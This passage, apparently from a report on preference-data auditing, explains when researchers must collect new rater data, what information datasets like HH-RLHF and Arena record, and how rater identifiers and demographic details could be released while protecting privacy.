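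Researchers need to collect new data when the existing responses never varied in the relevant way or when too few people from a group took part. An audit helps them decide what to collect. For example, if raters disagree about prose and lists, researchers can write the same answer in both formats and show the pair to new raters from each group. This costs more than editing old data, but it is the only option that adds evidence.

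### What a dataset needs to record

How far an audit can go depends on what the dataset's creators released:

| Information in the dataset | What an audit can estimate |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Which features vary |
| Choices | Average effects |
| A stable code for each rater | How effects vary between raters |
| Rater traits | Which traits account for the variation |
| Prompts that many raters share | Whether groups still differ on the same content |

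Many datasets record little besides the raters' choices. Kirk and colleagues note that HH-RLHF and Arena lack either stable rater identifiers or detailed information about raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, HH-RLHF had 115 raters, and 28 of them made most of the choices. Without identifiers, nobody can tell whether an average effect in HH-RLHF reflects a widespread preference or the habits of a few prolific raters. The 31-point penalty for refusals on Arena has the same problem. If a small group of visitors submitted most of the toxic requests, a developer might reasonably treat the penalty differently than if it came from voters in general.

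Developers reveal even less about the people whose choices they use to train their own chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis finding that reports on major models almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. They call for releasing each rater's individual choices and keeping better records of who the raters are.

A few demographic traits can identify one person in a small panel, so creators have a legitimate privacy reason to be cautious about publishing them. A random code for each rater reveals much less and is enough to measure how much raters disagree. Creators who cannot safely publish traits could release the codes with broad demographic categories, or run the demographic tests themselves and publish the size and uncertainty of each difference.
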